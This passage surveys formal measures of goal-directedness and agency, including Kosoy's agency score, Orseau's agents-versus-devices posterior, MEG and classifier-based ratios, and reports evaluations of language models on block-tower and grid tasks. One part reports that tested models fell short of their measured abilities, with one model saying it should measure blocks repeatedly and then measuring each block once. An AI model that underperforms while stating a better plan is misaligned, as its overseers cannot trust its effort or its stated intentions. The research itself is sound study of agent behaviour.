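The conjecture Kosoy considered most important is that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. She conjectured that if a policy has a very high score for one pair of goal and beliefs, and an equally high score for another pair, then a policy that is optimal for the second pair would also be nearly optimal for the first. She contrasted this with Armstrong's thesis that we can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone.

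A commenter objected that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture wouldn't let us infer which one the agent has. Kosoy replied that an assistant doesn't need to know the agent's exact utility function if it can act well according to that function. She had in mind an assistant that has more computing power than the person it observes and would pursue the person's goal better than the person can. But in the same reply she said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, although some other version might work.

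A related conjecture in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, about how far an agent's policy determines its utility function, is also false as written. A commenter suggested changing the utility function only in situations that the agent's policy avoids. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture, since we can set the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes.

Suppose that two of the driver's four routes to the airport begin with a right turn and that she always begins with a left. The goal "Reach the airport, but a trip that begins with a right turn is worth nothing" then fits her behaviour as well as the original goal does. Only two routes satisfy it, so it scores 9 bits against a coin-tossing baseline. If the extra clause adds 2 bits to the description length, bringing it to 5, the agency score is 9 − 5 = 4, against 5 for the simple goal. The posterior odds for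 the simple goal are therefore only 2 to 1, and an assistant that picked the other goal would refuse to begin with a right turn even when a closed road left no alternative.

Kosoy suggested ways to repair the conjecture. Another commenter then constructed two utility functions that differ even close to the agent's actual path but are both maximized by always taking the same action. That policy is as simple as the stuck wheel's, so its score is low, and restricting the conjecture to highly intelligent agents could exclude it. The commenter suspected that uncomputable policies have the same problem, but found it hard to construct an example.

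## Estimating the scores when exact values cannot be computed

We could work out the driver's scores by hand because we invented the town, its eight destinations and the code for naming them. For a real system we would have to estimate both terms of the agency score, g and K(U), and the errors in the two terms aren't always in the same direction.

### Upper bounds on complexity

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a program shorter than a million bits could use it to find and print the first string with K above a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print such a string.

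We can still find upper bounds on K(x), because K(x) is at most the length of any program that outputs x. If we ran all the short programs side by side, we would eventually find the shortest one that outputs x. But some programs run forever, and we can't always tell which, so we would never know that we had found it.

How this affects an agency score depends on the baseline. With a coin-tossing baseline, g doesn't involve K. If our description of the goal is longer than necessary, we subtract too much and the estimate is too low. For example, if we used 12 bits to describe the airport when 3 would do, the driver would score −4 instead of 5. The highest score we find is also too low if we overlook the best goal. These errors are fairly harmless, because further searching can only raise the score.

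With a simplicity prior, g also depends on complexity, and we overestimate g if we overlook short programs for successful policies. Suppose we know the driver's routes from 100 starting points but haven't noticed that they follow from a map and a planner. If the only programs we know of are tables of routes, the successful ones have a combined weight of about 2^(−800), and she scores 797 bits. Once we find the 323-bit program, her score drops to 320. Overlooking short programs raises the score and overestimating K(U) lowers it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

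### A constant larger than the score

The driver's score of 5 bits for a single trip depends on a code that names the airport in 3 bits. An ordinary programming language would need far more than 8 bits to define an airport, so her score would be negative. Her score of 797 bits from 100 starting points is more robust. With a coin-tossing baseline, only the goal's complexity, K, depends on the universal machine, so if changing the machine shifted K by up to 300 bits, she would still score at least 497.

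More data doesn't always solve this problem, though. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare describing a system as a "device", by a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, with describing it as an "agent", by a function that it optimizes. They point out that a simplicity prior over devices includes an interpreter for all agents, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than the interpreter's length to the description.

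Suppose both descriptions of the driver can use the same map. The interpreter is then her 20-bit planner, so however many trips we watch, the evidence can never favour an agent over a device by more than about a million (2^20) to 1. On a machine with a built-in route-finder, the limit would be close to even odds. The choice of machine soon stops affecting our predictions of her next turn, but it still affects whether we judge her to be an agent, because the two descriptions end up making the same predictions.

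Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the simplicity prior with a speed prior, a computable variant that also penalizes running time. This heavily penalizes the interpreter, but it may then make everything look like an agent, because planning time counts against the devices but not against the agent descriptions. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The factor of two is only an example, and a different factor could change whether a system is classified as an agent or a device.

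### A trillion random policies

Even with the coin-tossing baseline, we need to know how often a random policy does as well as the agent. For the driver, about 25,600 trips by coin-tossing cars would produce about 100 arrivals. That would typically give the probability to within 10% and her score to within about 0.14 bits.

Suppose a maze has a single path, 20 moves long, from the start to the exit, and a policy assigns one of four moves to each cell. If we choose the moves at random, the policy reaches the exit only if it has the right move in all 20 cells on the path. The probability of this is 4^(−20), or 2^(−40), so reaching the exit scores 40 bits. But we would need to try about a trillion random policies, on average, to see one succeed, which would take 35 years at a thousand policies per second. If we tried a million and none succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence only that reaching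 the exit scores at least 18 bits.

Sampling in stages takes much less computation. We first measure how often random policies get through the first five cells, which happens about once in 1,024 attempts. We then keep those five moves, choose the others at random and measure how often the policies get through the next five cells. Four stages of about 100,000 policies each would be enough to estimate all 40 bits. But this only works if we can recognize partial progress. We couldn't use it on a lock that opens for one 40-bit number, because we couldn't tell when the first ten digits were right.

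Sampling from a simplicity prior is also difficult because each random policy is the output of a random program, and some programs never finish.

### Are the exact scores still useful as standards?

A defender of these scores could reply that an ideal quantity can be useful even if we can only approximate it, just as people use file compressors to estimate K without expecting to find the shortest program. This reply works well for the coin-tossing baseline if we can count or sample the successful policies, because shorter descriptions of goals then give tighter lower bounds on the score. Two people who disagree about a score can settle it by checking whose description is shorter.

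The reply is weaker for a simplicity prior, where finding one more program can lower the estimate from 797 bits to 320, and we never know how much further it will fall. The range of the search is also a problem. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that computing one of Kosoy's definitions requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal machines. We can still use an ideal definition to prove theorems, but we can't use it to tell how close a particular estimate is to the exact value. The measures people have computed use a limited set of goals and a simpler baseline instead.

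### Agents and devices on a grid

The measure proposed by Orseau and colleagues is a posterior probability. They start with even odds between the two kinds of description and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the system's actions averaged over a set of agents, and M_d is the same probability averaged over a set of devices. The agent code is shorter than the device code by log₂(M_g / M_d) bits. The baseline is therefore the best simple mechanical explanation rather than random behaviour.

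An agent in their model takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and a worse one with probability ε. They don't assume a value for ε but average over all values from 0 to 1. If T⁺ of the T actions are among the best, this averaging contributes a factor of

1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)),

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ actions are the good ones. For the driver's ten correct turns, the factor is 1/11, or 3.5 bits. Adding 3 bits for the airport and 2 for her choice among the four routes gives 8.5 bits, against 10 for listing the turns. She saves only 1.5 bits instead of 5, because we have to pay for not knowing how reliable she is. That cost grows slowly, reaching only 10 bits in total after 100 trips.

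Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on hand-made paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is one of the balloons. A device responds only to the contents of the cell ahead and its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible deterministic rules. The table converts their results from natural logarithms to bits.

| Behaviour | Device code | Agent code | Shorter code |
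|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device, by 28.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent, by 9.9 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent, by 16.6 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device, by 36.7 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent, by 49.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, by 3.6 |

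(For the system that turns at walls, the paper also prints a posterior probability that implies a difference of about 25 bits.)

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent needn't be efficient. The balloon is hard enough to reach that the goal still helps to predict the path. For the system that changes goals, the agent code allows a switch with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without that allowance, the agent code takes 132.9 bits, which is longer than the device code.

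The formula gives the random mover a 92% probability of being a device. But a plain list of its 100 moves takes 200 bits, at 2 bits each, so neither code is useful. The posterior only compares the two explanations with each other, so we also need to compare both with a plain list to see whether either is good.

We also let the agent codes use the maze and the planner without counting the bits needed to describe them, but we don't even give the devices their position. If a system took the same path to the magenta balloon every day, a device given its position would soon predict the moves as well as the agent code does. The 9.9 bits therefore depend on which devices we allow, much as the driver's score depends on whether we count the bits needed to describe her map.

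### Predicting each choice: MEG

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also measures prediction, but compares an agent with uniformly random choices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function U. For each expected utility that a policy can achieve, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it. This choice assumes a level of performance on U and as little else as possible about the agent.

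For a single decision, such a policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(β·u(a)). This is the Boltzmann optimizer again, applied to actions that start out equally likely. A higher β makes the best action more probable, and a negative β favours the worst actions. These policies are called soft-optimal. For sequences of decisions, the same idea applies to the expected value of what follows.

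MEG uses the value of β that best predicts what the agent does:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, s is the situation at each decision, and n is the number of available actions. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. With base 2, the result is in bits.)

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal prediction gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. Coding the mouse's choice with this prediction takes 0.72 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a uniform guess, so the mouse's MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

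A driver who always reaches the airport has a MEG of 8 bits, the same as her optimization power. If she arrives nine times in ten, her MEG is 6.7 bits, which is also her score on Garrabrant's measure with the divergence reversed. The two scores are equal because, of all policies that arrive that often, the soft-optimal one has the smallest divergence from coin tossing. For a known utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility, at least in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

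MEG doesn't change if we multiply the utilities by a constant, even a negative one, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They suggest giving the score a minus sign when the policy does worse than random. However, pursuing a goal and avoiding it don't always score equally. A driver who reliably misses the airport scores only 0.006 bits, because coin-tossing drivers nearly always miss it too.

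MEG therefore can't distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's genuine planner and reward from the pair with both reversed. Adding the minus sign distinguishes them, but requires the same normative assumption as optimization power.

### How MEG avoids the trillion samples

An agent that always follows the 20-move path through the maze has a MEG of 40 bits if it gets only 20 moves. We can calculate this by adding 2 bits per move, without waiting for a random policy to succeed. MacDermott and colleagues also show that a set of recorded trajectories is enough to estimate the average.

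The main computation is calculating the soft-optimal policies. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards through every state, then adjusts β until the model's expected utility matches the agent's. This is easy for a small maze, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that it may be infeasible for large problems. The calculation also requires access to the environment, because we need to know what other policies would have achieved.

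Interaction between agents can increase the computation needed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two mice competing for the same cheese, each of which has to predict the other, and argues that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second mouse's policy is fixed, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings. The paper's objection is stronger when each mouse adapts its policy to the other's.

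### When the goal is unknown

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions and use the highest MEG they find. They don't penalize goals that take longer to describe, so they don't need to estimate K. But without a penalty, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score for the goal "do exactly what this policy does". They avoid this by choosing which variables the goal can depend on, such as the agent's location. Because of the same problem, they say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

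They tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind blows it one extra square upwards 30% of the time. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. For the unknown goal, they trained a small neural network to assign a utility to each square.

One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy each time. The scores appear to use natural logarithms, in which case we can multiply them by 1.44 to get bits.

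| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of goal pursuit. The score for the actual reward therefore falls at first, though it rises slightly at four squares. The score for the best utility found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its moves better than the actual reward does. We can't tell from its behaviour whether its goal is to reach any goal square or only the nearest ones.

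The first row shows that the search can miss the best answer. If the network can represent the actual reward, the highest score must be at least 37.8, but the search found only 34.3 on average. As MacDermott and colleagues warn, the search gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

In the other experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but sometimes acted at random. With ε at 0.1, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With ε at 0.5, it scored 0.20 and 2.9. The scores for the actual reward may be so low because soft-optimal policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. The gap of more than ten to one is a reason for caution, because the network may have found a utility function that fits the agent's habits rather than its goal. Without a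 penalty for complexity, we can't tell from the score alone whether this happened.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a distant result only through certain intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the result, provided we search all utility functions over each. An agent pursuing a goal for next week must therefore also seem to pursue one for tomorrow. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, but we can't tell from a high score which goal is final.

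Finally, MEG covers only the situations the agent gets into. Two policies that differ only in their first move could get very different scores, because that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

### Comparing two ways of generating policies

Xu and Rivera avoid assigning a particular goal to the agent. They ask whether its policy is more likely to come from one way of generating policies than from another:

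G(π) = P(π | first method) / P(π | second method).

They consider three methods:

- Choose the policy uniformly at random.
- Choose a random reward for every state or transition, then choose a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
- Do the same, but give significant rewards to only a few states or transitions.

The last method uses sparse rewards as a substitute for simple goals, so it doesn't need K either.

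For the driver, we can divide the town into the airport and 15 other districts and give each a random reward. The airport has the highest reward with probability 1/16. If we then pick a random route to the best district, the probability of getting her route is 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64, since four routes lead to the airport. Picking from all routes at random gives 1/1,024, so G is 16, or 4 bits. This equals her 8 bits of optimization power minus the 4 bits needed to name one of 16 districts. If 200 routes lead to some other district, each scores −1.6 bits, because picking from all routes at random produces it more often than picking a random goal first.

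Calculating these probabilities directly is infeasible in larger environments. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy probability c of coming from the first method, then G = c / (1 − c). A score of 40 bits would require c to be within a trillionth of 1. They recognize that policies that are easy to tell apart could cause numerical problems, and suggest multiplying several smaller ratios, as in estimating a rare event in stages.

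Their first test used 10,000 random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. The next most useful was how many other states the policy could reach directly from the states it visited. But the classifiers and features they tried could not adequately separate sparse rewards from dense ones. In less structured environments, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so the ratio can detect very little.

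They then tried Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. The classifiers could separate policies trained on sparse and dense rewards, but Xu and Rivera call the tests on new policies inconclusive. In one test, they altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The damaged policies should have scored lower, but they scored about the same.

For the language model LLaMA-2-7B, they replaced sparse rewards with a sparse training loss. They trained some copies on one or ten randomly chosen tokens (the units of text that the model processes) in each sequence and others on every token. A classifier trained on the internal activations of models that had learned from one set of mathematics problems could still rank models trained on another set. This is evidence that the training method leaves a recognizable trace, but it isn't much evidence about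 goals, since training a model to predict fewer tokens doesn't give it any particular goal.

### Performance relative to ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* gives up on bits. It defines goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R_c is what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities.

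In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm but actually averages 16.4. It scores 1.4/2.3, or about 0.61. (The last two heights are invented.)

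To find R_c, the researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall a tower it would build with errors of that size. They did the same for tasks where the model had to divide the blocks into two nearly equal towers. In one version the model only had to state its answer, and in another it had to build the towers despite random disturbances and distractions. A fourth task combined measuring with building.

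The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. Most didn't fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

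The score differs from ordinary performance. No model was perfect at building two towers under disturbance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it remained far below its estimated ability.

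This approach avoids all three obstacles. The prompt specifies the goal, so the researchers don't need K, a universal machine, or a search over goals. They need only average performance, which they could estimate from simulations and 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. However, the score doesn't measure how hard the goal was to achieve. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1 on both an easy task and a hard one, whereas optimization power would give the two tasks different numbers of bits.

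The estimate of ability could also be wrong. If a model doesn't try hard on the separate parts, R_c is too low and its score is too high. If it doesn't see how the parts fit together, a failure of planning would look like a lack of effort. The researchers found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though they needed a hint on some tasks. To test whether longer conversations explained the poor results, the researchers also took the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length wasn't the full explanation.

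The evaluation covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still have other goals. For example, developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring blocks over and over.

### Later work on language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to grids, using OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as the agent. The model could see the whole grid and was asked to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls.

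They measured how often the model's moves were optimal and how far its choices differed from those of an optimal policy. For the second, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from the midpoint between them. It never exceeds 1 bit, whereas a KL divergence becomes infinite if the model makes a move that the optimal policy never makes. They estimated the model's probabilities by counting its moves over repeated runs. They could not use the probabilities it assigned after reasoning, because by then it gave almost all the probability to one move.

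The model did worse in larger grids and grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A utility function that rewards only the goal square would not capture this habit.

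Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps to distinguish a model that does not pursue its goal from one that represents the goal in the wrong place. Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

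None of these papers reports Kosoy's agency score for any system, or MEG for a language model. Orseau and colleagues computed their posterior for paths they drew themselves, and MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for policies in CliffWorld. Xu and Rivera came closest to applying a likelihood ratio to a real system, but with LLaMA-2-7B they classified training methods, not policies. Arghal and colleagues used grids of at most 225 cells, so computing MEG for GPT-OSS-20B's recorded moves should be feasible, at least for the goal the model was given.
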